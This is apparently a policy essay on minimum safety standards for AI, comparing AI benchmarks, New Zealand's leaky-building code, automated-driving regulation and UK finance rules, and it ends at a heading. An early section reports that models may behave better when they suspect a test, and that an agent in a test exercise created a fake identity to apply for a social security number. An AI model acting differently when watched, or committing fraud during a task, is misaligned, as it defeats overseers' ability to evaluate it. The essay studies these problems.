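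El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, describe how quickly benchmarks now become saturated, meaning that the leading models all score too high for the test to separate them. They recommend that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark at first, an approach that Humanity's Last Exam followed. This is good advice for ranking models but not for setting a minimum safety standard, because a safety test is still useful when every product passes. Brake tests are kept even when every new car passes, and a test of scan readers would still be useful if every one on the market found 99% of bleeds.

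A bigger threat to a minimum standard is that a high score can stop being good evidence of ability. According to a September 2026 account by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in public software projects, had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A standard that required a minimum score on the benchmark would have passed models that remembered a fix and rejected others that had found a valid one.

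NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce the first of these problems, but that is awkward for a published standard. NERC can publish its N-1 test because knowing that an engineer will delete each line in turn does not help a weak network pass. But a published set of questions can end up in a model's training data even if nobody intends to cheat. A standard could instead publish the rules for writing questions and let an independent laboratory keep the questions private, as exam boards do. The laboratory would then have to show that each new set was as hard as the last.

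### Behaviour in the test and behaviour in use

Recent models often give signs of suspecting that they are being tested, a problem that does not arise with a relay. A relay responds the same way to a technician's test current as to an identical current caused by a lightning strike. A language model receives a whole situation in words, which may include clues that it is a test, such as an implausible company, a toy version of a familiar tool or a task that nobody would set in real life. If the model behaves better when it notices such clues, the test measures how it behaves when watched. Repeating the test would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

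The nearest precedent in engineering is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution during it. But Volkswagen's engineers had written that behaviour into the code, where investigators could look for it. A language model can behave differently in a test without anyone programming it to, and testers have no reliable way to find out whether it is doing so. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any remarks a model makes about being tested, but warns that a model that makes no such remarks may still have noticed the test.

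In Seah and colleagues' exercise, one agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while warning that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. It failed the test, but the failure is hard to interpret because the agent might have refused if it had thought the request was real. An unrealistic test can therefore make a system look worse as well as better. Singapore's institute (SG AISI) has since worked with a partner on more realistic tasks, tools and environments, described in *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*.

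This problem is much smaller for the hospitals' scan reader, assuming it only labels images. Its miss rate would still depend on the choice of test scans, but testers can reduce that problem by collecting scans from the hospitals that will use the system.

### Standards under way

El Filali and Bedar point out that the EU's AI Act already requires some providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools", but gives little guidance on what those are. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, have two relevant series of standards. ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks, the type of software behind most modern AI, and ISO/IEC 42119 covers the testing of AI systems. The table gives their latest status, as listed in 2026 in the catalogues of ISO, the IEC and national standards bodies.

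| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 | Overview of robustness assessment | Technical report, 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Mathematical proof of robustness | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical assessment of robustness | Draft, voting closed by June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | Applying software testing standards to AI | Published in November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Second final draft, February 2026 |
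| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses | Early project, begun in April 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Testing AI systems that generate text | Early project, working group draft |

The nearest thing to a grid engineer's test is in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), prepared in collaboration with the European committee that is now restarting its own work on robustness. It explains how to prove properties of a network instead of estimating them from samples. One such property is stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. For a scan $x$ with pixels $x_i$ and a network that gives it the label $f(x)$, a typical stability requirement would be

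$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

In words, the label must not change if the brightness of any or all pixels shifts by up to $\varepsilon$. The analysis can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. If one laboratory proves the statement for a network, another cannot disprove it for the same network, which is an advantage over a benchmark score.

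The requirement covers only a small part of what a hospital needs, though. A network can meet it while consistently giving the wrong label, and a scan from an unfamiliar machine may differ from the originals by far more than $\varepsilon$. Raising $\varepsilon$ doesn't solve this, because a small, faint bleed changes only a few pixels slightly, and a network that ignored every such change would miss it. Someone with medical knowledge would have to choose $\varepsilon$. The methods can also be hard to scale up, which is a serious limitation because the largest language models are much bigger than an image classifier.

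The 42119 series covers more kinds of system but is less far along. Its published part adapts existing software testing standards to AI, with test methods chosen according to the risks. ISO/IEC sent the part on verification and validation back to its committee in October 2025, before the second final draft. Singapore proposed the part on generative AI, and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind. In April 2026 it was still a proposal for experts to discuss.

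The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had a draft on best practices for automated benchmark evaluations out for public comment in early 2026 (NIST, 2026). The NAAIMES guidance of July 2026 builds on that draft. It recommends that evaluators state what they are measuring, keep the questions they use for tuning separate from those they use for the final score, and report uncertainty. These steps would prevent many of the problems in the pilot exercise. But the institutes have agreed only on how to run the easiest tests. The guidance leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results.

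Their disagreements were already clear in February. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists how to test a whole AI system, rather than the model inside it, as an unsettled question. This is the main question for hospitals because a patient's safety depends on the radiologists, the queue and the software together. Agents are the network's next priority, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

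MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released AILuminate, a voluntary safety benchmark for chatbots, in December 2024. AILuminate sends a chatbot prompts from 12 categories of hazard, some of them kept secret, uses AI graders to count the unsafe responses and awards one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". Most of the grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a set of reference models. MLCommons therefore doesn't have to decide how many unsafe responses are acceptable, but a chatbot graded "good" is only about as safe as the reference models. The benchmark also tests what a chatbot says, which has little bearing on whether a hospital can cope when an AI service fails.

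### Testing before anyone agrees

David Manheim objected to this whole approach in a 2023 essay, *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*. He argued that a safety test means little unless someone has first defined what would count as unsafe, because saying a system passed makes no sense if no result could have counted as a failure.

Seah and colleagues had a version of this problem. Their first instructions to the AI graders listed only ways to fail, and the graders marked some successful outcomes as failures. The researchers had to rewrite the instructions to define passes as well. The first set of scores would have looked just as precise if they had published it.

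Still, people can recognise many faults without a general definition of safety, such as an agent moving money out of stolen accounts. A test that catches an agent doing this gives its developer something to fix. El Filali and Bedar describe another use for tests, comparing scores before and after a change. The scan reader's supplier could do this with each update, and a sudden drop would be a warning even if nobody had agreed on an acceptable miss rate.

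Manheim's objection is much stronger against certificates than against tests. A failed test reveals a fault, but a pass shows only that the faults tested for did not appear this time. A regulator could reasonably require companies to run tests, keep the records and explain any drop in performance. It would be a mistake to let a company call its system safe because it had passed, and auditors who check AI developers will also be tempted to treat a pass as proof of safety.

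For the hospitals, the most promising standard test is still the drill with the AI service switched off, which doesn't test the AI. The result won't become outdated when models improve, and the model can't behave differently during the test because it isn't running. But staff may work faster when they know someone is timing them, so hospitals should hold some drills without warning.

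## New Zealand's building code and the leaking houses

A regulator can write an outcome-based requirement without a dependable test for it, as New Zealand did for its buildings in the early 1990s. Over the next decade or so, builders put up tens of thousands of homes whose walls let in rain and could not dry out.

### From rules to results

According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the building industry had complained of heavy-handed regulation since the late 1970s, and the government spent much of the 1980s reviewing the rules. The Building Act 1991 then replaced detailed prescriptions with a national code, in force from 1 January 1993, that stated the results buildings had to achieve. The government hoped this would make building more innovative and efficient. The Act also let private certifiers compete with local councils to check plans and inspect work.

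The code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water "that could cause undue dampness, or damage to building elements". To comply, a designer could copy an Acceptable Solution, a design the regulator had already approved, or use a Verification Method, an approved test or calculation. Anything else was an Alternative Solution, which a council or certifier could approve if it was "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the design met the code.

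The regulator, the Building Industry Authority, later commissioned an inquiry into the leaks. *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) noted that the Verification Method for rain was nine lines long. It referred to a laboratory test, AS/NZS 4284, but suppliers could get a cladding accepted without running the test. According to Building Today, a trade magazine, the Acceptable Solution gave only nominal coverage to three types of wall cladding and no effective coverage to windows.

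### How the walls won approval

From the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style of house became popular in New Zealand's cities. It had plastered walls and balconies, and it had no eaves, so a larger house could fit on an expensive plot. Builders fixed the cladding, usually fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene, to a timber frame, often without a drainage gap between the two. From 1995 the timber was often untreated.

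Older walls had leaked too, but they generally let the water drain or dry out. The new walls relied on a sealed outer face. When a joint opened, wind drove rain through it, the water stayed inside, and fungus attacked the frame. Hunn and colleagues saw evidence of frames that had largely rotted within two years of construction.

Councils and certifiers lacked the expertise to judge every new cladding, so they relied on appraisals, which are technical opinions from an outside body. The leading appraiser, the Building Research Association of New Zealand (BRANZ), had appraised about 26 cladding systems, but the inquiry knew of no specific tests for rain getting through the walls. Recent BRANZ certificates stated that a product would "meet, or contribute to meeting" the code if designed, installed and maintained as instructed, so an inspector could learn very little from them about the finished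 wall.

The Act also provided a stricter route, in which the regulator could accredit a product. Councils then had to accept the product but were protected from legal liability. By 2002 the regulator had accredited 11 products, none of them claddings. Some cladding manufacturers had applied without enough evidence and then dropped their applications. Manufacturers complained that accreditation was slow and expensive. They also complained that it had no commercial benefit, which was true because councils accepted appraisals anyway.

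Competition between certifiers could have made matters worse, since a strict certifier risks losing customers. But Hunn and colleagues heard much the same complaints about councils as about private certifiers. Some councils judged their staff by how many consents they issued and how quickly. The law did not require councils or certifiers to inspect buildings, and few inspectors checked the waterproofing before the cladding hid it. Several people told the inquiry that market fees would not cover an inspection at that stage, which suggests that price competition did some harm.

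The damage was inside the walls, and few people had reason to publicise it. Owners worried about the value of their homes, builders worried about claims, and many lawsuits ended in confidential settlements. Vancouver had stopped most construction with plaster-and-insulation claddings in January 1996, but New Zealand's regulator did not appoint its inquiry until February 2002. The regulator told the responsible minister about the problem only that April, and its chairman later apologised for the delay, according to Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*.

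### Estimates of the damage

At first nobody knew how many homes leaked. A private company had inspected 287 homes for prospective buyers and found unacceptable moisture in about 60%, but critics called the sample unrepresentative. Hunn and colleagues estimated that repairing the apartments built over a decade would cost NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million, assuming that half of those with the new claddings needed work, at NZ$20,000 each. Some people told them even this was too high.

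The inquiry's estimate was far too low. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes built from 1992 to 2008 had weathertightness problems. Its consensus figure was 42,000 homes, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars. That is about NZ$270,000 per home, including legal and other costs, or more than 13 times what the inquiry had assumed for an apartment.

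Layton warns against treating the NZ$11.3 billion repair bill as the cost of the 1991 reform. The figure is NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices, but that only adjusts for inflation. More importantly, some homes would have leaked under the old rules too, so a fair comparison would exclude those homes and count any savings from cheaper building. Layton thinks it is just conceivable that the reform produced a net benefit. That seems generous, but the repair bill alone isn't enough to tell whether it did.

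### Vague goals, bad walls or weak accountability

Earlier reviews blamed the performance-based law itself, and many people regard the case as an example of how not to write such a law. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, question that conclusion. Hunn and colleagues also found too little evidence to blame the performance-based approach, although they wanted much more detail in the documents beneath the code.

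The code's vague wording contributed to the damage. Its supporting documents on structure contained detailed criteria, while its provisions on moisture and durability left almost everything to judgement, so inspectors put more effort into checking structure. The same councils and certifiers applied both parts under the same Act, so the difference in effort probably came from the documents.

Building Today defends the code by arguing that no leaky building complied with it. This is probably true, but it would not have helped an inspector much. If the clearest evidence of a breach is a rotten frame, the code is more useful to a court after a building has failed than to someone checking plans before it is built.

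More detail would not have been enough either, because some of the existing detail was bad. The Acceptable Solution for moisture allowed builders to weatherproof joints with proprietary seals and sealants. The industry treated this as an adequate minimum, and Hunn and colleagues saw many leaks clearly caused by relying on it.

Materials and workmanship explain why the walls leaked. More than half of about 800 apartment complexes built between 1980 and 1995 in Vancouver, where New Zealand's code did not apply, also leaked. Within New Zealand, large housing companies that kept to proven designs generally avoided the problem. The worst projects combined complicated shapes with dozens of subcontractors, some of whom did not see the need for flashings, the strips that direct water away from joints. Councils nevertheless kept approving the walls, which poor workmanship doesn't explain.

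In *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007), the political scientist Peter May drew on experience with building and fire safety, food safety and nuclear power. He found that gaps in accountability can undermine regimes that regulate systems or results, and can lead to subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Hunn and colleagues likewise called a lack of accountability the "single thread" running through the building sector. In extracts from their final section published by the journalist Andrew Laxon, they wrote that the regulator had too little authority and "needs teeth".

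The law on liability complicates this explanation. Palmer, in *Local Authority Liability in New Zealand for Defective Homes*, describes a 1996 case in which the Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, accepted that an English ruling against council liability for defective homes did not apply in New Zealand. Councils therefore knew they might have to pay for faulty homes, and they approved the walls anyway. A lawsuit might take years to arrive, while staff had to meet their consent targets immediately. Councils had also received legal advice that an appraisal should be enough to justify approval, so the threat of liability encouraged them to collect documents without checking whether the walls worked.

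Owners struggled to recover their money. Many builders and developers had gone out of business or disappeared, which often left the council as the only party to sue. Under a later government scheme, the state and participating councils each paid a quarter of approved repair costs if the owner agreed not to sue them. Owners had to pay the other half themselves or recover it from someone else. The national regulator avoided almost all liability. North Shore City Council argued that the regulator, which severely criticised the council's inspection practices in 2003, had been negligent in approving them in 1995. The Supreme Court ended that claim in a split decision, according to vLex's *The BIA and leaky buildings*.

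Weak accountability therefore helps explain why the approvals continued, but even with stronger liability, a council in 1995 would not have known which walls were going to rot. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on the case, explains more convincingly why nobody knew. Under the old rules, building methods changed in small steps, and the industry learned by trial and error. The new code allowed much larger changes in technology but displaced the institutions that had pooled technical knowledge, and no new ones replaced them.

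Regulatory Toolkit's *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* summarises later work by Zuccollo, Hensen and John Yeabsley that points to a similar gap. Local authorities ran the system separately, with weak feedback about how it was working. Insurance and lawsuits were poor at identifying and pricing the main causes of failure. To price a risk, an insurer needs to know the odds of failure, which it can't work out for a new type of wall with no record.

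All these explanations rest on patchy evidence. Don Bunting, an architect who chaired four building standards committees, complained that nobody had clearly analysed which structures and claddings were involved, or how many of the buildings had professional designers. Without that information, we cannot tell how much of the damage came from each cause.

### The repair

New Zealand kept its performance-based code but added more specific requirements. Before the inquiry reported, the regulator already had working groups rewriting the Acceptable Solution for moisture. The groups wanted precautions to increase with the risk to the building, and they treated the wall as a system instead of approving its parts separately. The regulator also planned to exclude walls that relied on a sealed outer face from the Acceptable Solution in high-risk areas, at least for a time. Builders had been using the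 newer claddings for years when, according to Bunting, the committee on the revision ran the first wind and water test on them.

The Building Act 2004 required councils to get accreditation from an outside body to approve buildings. That body examined their technical skills, resources, equipment and procedures. This added a process-based requirement for those enforcing an outcome-based code. Private companies could still apply if they had arrangements to protect consumers. When Layton wrote, 69 councils had accreditation and no private company did.

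Licensing building practitioners was meant to clarify responsibility, but a 2009 government review found that confusion remained. Many designers thought meeting the code was the builder's job, while many builders thought it was the council's. The government then decided to amend the Act to state that designers and builders were accountable.

The new system was more cautious, and EBOSS's *Is It Time for a Fundamental Review of the Building Act* (2021) argues that risk aversion has limited the benefits of a performance-based code. The new system has not stopped the leaks either. BRANZ (2020) reported that several recent studies had found weathertightness problems in houses less than ten years old. It did not say how common these problems were, so the new system may still have reduced them considerably.

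### When an outcome-based rule breaks down

New Zealand's experience suggests that an outcome-based rule is likely to fail if the harm appears late, nobody can measure performance at approval, and the approver does not bear the loss. These conditions make each other worse. Even without a good test, builders would have stopped using bad walls before covering thousands more houses if the walls had failed within weeks. Slow decay would also have mattered less if a laboratory test had predicted it reliably.

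The condition about bearing the loss needs some qualification, because councils eventually paid a good deal. But when they approved a wall, that cost was remote and uncertain, and an appraisal seemed to protect them.

A rule requiring hospitals that share an AI scan reader to cope with outages would avoid most of these problems, because a drill can test it. The EU AI Act's requirement for an "appropriate level" of accuracy is much more like the building code's ban on "undue dampness", because missed bleeds may come to light slowly and patients suffer most of the harm.

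The thesis suggests treating new technologies as explicit experiments. For example, a regulator might have allowed a new cladding on 100 houses and opened up some of the walls after two winters before allowing more. An AI supplier could release an update to five hospitals and have radiologists recheck its readings before the other 195 receive it. Where such experiments are difficult to carry out, the thesis recommends returning to small steps in high-risk areas, even though this would slow innovation.

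## Automated driving: a safety goal, a safety case and crash counts

Driverless taxis have spread in roughly this cautious way. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, tests its cars on closed courses and then in phases on public roads as it expands, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). By November 2026 it operated in about 15 US cities. No US federal standard specifies how well its software must drive, so regulators have had to judge its safety in other ways. They have one advantage over New Zealand's councils, because people usually notice a crash at once.

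### When nothing is broken

Car makers already had a detailed standard for safety-critical electronics, ISO 26262, first published in 2011. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a sensor going dead or a chip corrupting a number. Engineers work out how badly each malfunction could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it would matter, and whether the driver could keep control. The answers determine how rigorously they must design and test the part.

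This works well for a brake controller, which is safe as long as it does what a sensible specification tells it to do, but less well for a car that has to interpret a street. Suppose a robotaxi approaches a lane closed by a row of cones. Every camera and computer in the car works as specified, but the cones are further apart than any in the software's training data, so the software treats the lane as open and the car drives into it.

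ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a working system misjudges a scene. Engineers look for conditions that could cause this, such as low sun, unusual road markings or a person in a costume. They can fix the known hazards or keep the car away from them, for example by not operating in heavy rain. They can't write tests for situations nobody has thought of, so the company has to keep driving and simulating until new surprises become rare enough. The standard lets the company set its own criteria for how rare that is.

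*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, puts the same distinction into EU law. It separates "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, from "operational safety", which concerns hazards that arise without any system fault, such as a missed detection. A scan reader that starts missing small bleeds after an update has an operational safety problem in this sense, because it runs as its supplier built it.

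### Limits that physics can supply

As adopted in 2022, the EU regulation also contains some limits that a grid engineer would recognise. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is greater than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, $\beta$ is the car's maximum deceleration (6 m/s² with seated, belted passengers), $\rho$ is the 0.1 seconds it needs to start braking, and $\tau$ is the 0.3 seconds it needs to reach full braking force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. The other vehicle must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace.

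Braking distance has the same role for automated driving as the sag of a power line has for the grid. Two laboratories that measure it with a test track and a dummy should get about the same result.

The same regulation covers road works and police officers, but it gives no formula for them and requires only that the car "detect and respond appropriately". Where the regulation does set numerical parameters, a manufacturer may use its own instead if it documents them and shows that they leave no unreasonable risk.

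### How a safety case works

UL 4600, a standard published in 2020 by the US safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, can be used to judge the parts of driving that no formula covers. The company has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone independent then assesses it. The standard does not set a pass mark for driving. AI laboratories have since borrowed the idea of a safety case for their own models.

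A safety case starts with a broad claim, for example that a car is safe enough to carry passengers in one city, on mapped roads, in dry weather. The company divides this into narrower claims, one of which might be that the car handles lane closures safely. To support that claim, the company could argue that it has identified every type of closure the city uses, that the car responds properly to each type, and that the car stops somewhere safe if it cannot determine how to proceed. The evidence might be the city's permit records, simulations, track tests and logs from the road.

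An assessor can then challenge any part of the argument. Even if the track results are flawless, the claim fails if the list of closures leaves out the ones that crews set up at night behind a slow-moving lorry. UL 4600 helps by providing long lists of things a company might have forgotten.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it and wants it to succeed. A capable assessor can find its flaws, but a timid or overworked one may approve it because it is long and well organised, much as New Zealand's councils accepted appraisals of cladding. Even good assessors can disagree about what "safe enough" means, which the standard doesn't define.

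### The United Nations regulation

The UN's vehicle forum, where several dozen governments agree on common rules for cars, has built a scheme for automated driving around the safety case. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum approved the scheme on 24 June 2026. The scheme has two closely related texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that have joined a 1958 agreement on approving vehicles, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States.

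Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object first. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the treaty procedure is slower.

Global Technical Regulation 26 has no effect in a country until that country writes it into its own law. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't do so. This may be partly because federal law requires US vehicle standards to be specific and objective. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has kept to softer measures. It proposed a voluntary scheme in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation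 Program* (2025) and is now updating guidance it last published in 2017.

The UN scheme begins with the general goal that an automated car must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley analysed the draft and found other qualitative requirements, such as that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative ones.

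The manufacturer then has to show in a safety case that the car meets this goal. The testing paragraphs, quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, require the manufacturer to explain how its test scenarios cover the conditions the car will meet, and to state the measure and target it used to decide that the coverage was reasonable. An assessor can reject the case if the coverage falls short, but the manufacturer sets the target. The assessor must weigh road tests together with simulation and track tests, so Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, overstates its case when it concludes that miles driven are not evidence.

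Assessors also audit the company's safety management, meaning how it finds and handles hazards from the first design until the last car is retired. This is a process-based requirement and concerns the company more than the car. Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let them use the manufacturer's system description and the claims in its safety case to choose test scenarios. This is a reasonable way to check the claims, but an assessor who relied only on these sources could miss the same hazards the company missed.

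After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, investigate serious events and report them to the authorities. Each car carries a recorder for safety-related data, which could help investigators work out what went wrong, as disturbance recorders do for the grid.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. China said it was basing its national rules on the draft but adding more detailed provisions. Governments evidently agreed on how a company should argue that its cars are safe, but not on how safe a car has to be.

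Regulators are still working out what parts of the regulation mean. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the "competent and careful" standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Some manufacturers might compare the car with a model of a reference driver, and others with a list of things a good driver does. The forum may adopt guidance on such questions in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The regulation could be in force about two months earlier.

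Newer software may make safety cases harder to write. Some companies now use a single AI model for everything from reading camera images to deciding how to steer. In October 2026 Japan presented a plan, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, for dealing with such "end-to-end" systems, whose decisions are hard to inspect, reproduce or trace after an accident. A safety case that makes separate claims about seeing a cone and planning a route around it is hard to apply to a model that does not separate the two.

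### How many miles it takes

Crash records are a direct way to check the outcome. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers, using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Let $r$ be the death rate per mile and $n$ the number of miles driven. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is about $e^{-rn}$. To be 95% confident that a fleet with a clean record is no worse than human drivers, a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are must have at most a 5% chance of such a record:

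$$e^{-rn} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r} = \frac{2.996}{0.0000000109} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

A fleet with half the human death rate could easily fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

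More frequent harms are much easier to judge. The table repeats the calculation with Kalra and Paddock's rates for injuries and reported crashes. A fleet needs about 96 events to estimate its own rate to within 20%. The last column gives the distance it would have to drive to record that many if its rate were close to the human one.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no events | Miles needed to estimate the rate within 20% |
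|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

A footnote in the EU regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the same formula, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that, which is about 900 million miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. No company could do this before launch, but the footnote lets manufacturers use other measures.

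### Waymo's record

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

The reported 82% reduction in injuries is too large to be due to chance. At the national rate in the table, human drivers would have caused about 208 injuries over 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction would leave about 37. Allowing for chance variation in a count that small, the true reduction would be between about 75% and 87%. These numbers are rough because Waymo counted crashes instead of injured people and used its own comparison group, but they show roughly how precisely that much driving can measure a reduction in injuries.

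The same miles provide little evidence about deaths. Average human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would have fallen just short of the 95% test.

The result also depends on which humans Waymo is compared with. The national average includes drunk drivers, old cars and fast rural roads, while robotaxis are fairly new cars that mostly drive in cities. A fair comparison has to match the places and types of road. Even then, police records miss many minor crashes between human drivers, while robotaxi companies have to report incidents to NHTSA. Comparing minor crashes can therefore make human drivers look safer than they are. Someone also has to decide whether to count a crash in which a speeding driver hits a stopped robotaxi.

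Waymo did the analysis itself and has an interest in the result. But its cars would be no safer than human drivers only if its estimate of the human injury-crash rate were more than five times too high, and errors in matching roads or reporting are unlikely to be that large.

It is harder to say whether Waymo would meet the UN goal, because the benchmark there is a competent and careful driver, who is better than the average one. If such drivers had half the average death rate, a fleet would need to drive 550 million miles without a death to show that it matched them. The EU regulation uses a less demanding comparison, with manually driven vehicles in similar services and situations.

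Waymo also changes its software, so its 270 million miles were not all driven with the current version. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and has used its current version for six weeks. In those 24 million miles, average human drivers would cause about 18 injuries, and a fleet with 82% fewer would cause about three. If an update doubled the injury rate, the count might rise from three to six or seven. That increase would be hard to distinguish from bad luck, and six weeks of data would show almost nothing about deaths.

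Miles driven before a software update are still some evidence about the updated car's safety if most of the software stayed the same, but the company has to argue this for each update. The EU regulation makes that argument easier to check by requiring the car to record which software version was running at the time of each event.

Near misses could provide evidence faster than crashes because they are more common. The European Commission tested some warning measures on a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means that, given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. But the data came from human drivers, and driverless cars may get into dangerous situations for reasons other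 than following too closely.

### Three cars in a construction zone

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto reports that three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions.

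Waymo said that the incidents near the Highway 101 site involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway driving elsewhere, having allowed it in five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second halt to its freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

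The trips into the closure added miles but no injuries, so they very slightly lower the injury-crash rate, even though road workers on foot depend on cars staying outside the cones. A regulator could count incursions per million miles, but someone would first have to decide that an incursion is a failure even if nobody gets hurt. The DMV used its judgement to decide this after the events.

If Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers on freeways as they are overall, the ban may put some passengers in more danger by leaving them to ride with human drivers. But Waymo has a much shorter record on freeways than overall, and mistakes there happen at high speed. The DMV had also seen the problem come back after Waymo tried to fix it, which is a good reason to act before the first death. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the ban will stay until Waymo corrects the issues.

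The incident also undermines the mileage calculation's assumption that errors are independent. Three cars with the same software can each misread the same cones in the same way, whereas three human drivers who enter the same closure have usually made separate mistakes or followed one another. A software flaw that appears only in a rare situation can therefore affect many cars at once, even after hundreds of millions of miles of safe driving.

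### What a shared AI service lacks

Harm rates are relatively easy to measure in driving because a mile is a rough but workable unit of exposure. The supplier of the hospitals' scan reader can similarly count scans, although some missed bleeds are never discovered. A general-purpose model has no such unit when one customer uses it to write letters and another to check prescriptions.

Human drivers also provide a baseline for automated driving. Radiologists' miss rates can provide one for a single scan reading, but not for a failure across all 200 hospitals, because radiologists at that many hospitals practically never start missing the same kind of bleed on the same morning.

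The lack of independent events is the most serious problem. Suppose the 200 hospitals each send the service 20 scans a day, and it reads 400,000 scans in 100 days without a serious error. If errors were independent, the mileage formula would put the error rate below about 1 in 130,000 scans, with 95% confidence. But if the main danger is a bad update, and the supplier released three updates in that time, there have been only three trials. Three good updates show, with the same confidence, only that the chance of a bad update is below about 63%. It would take 59 good updates in a row to bring that limit below 5%, or almost five years at one a month.

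## Disruption limits in United Kingdom finance

Financial regulators in the United Kingdom assume that every important service will fail at some point, and they limit how much disruption each failure may cause. They don't ask banks to estimate the chance of a bad update, and the limit is the same whether the cause is a flood, a cyber attack or an AI model.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wrote the rules. The PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, while the FCA protects customers and markets.

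### From a list of services to a tested limit

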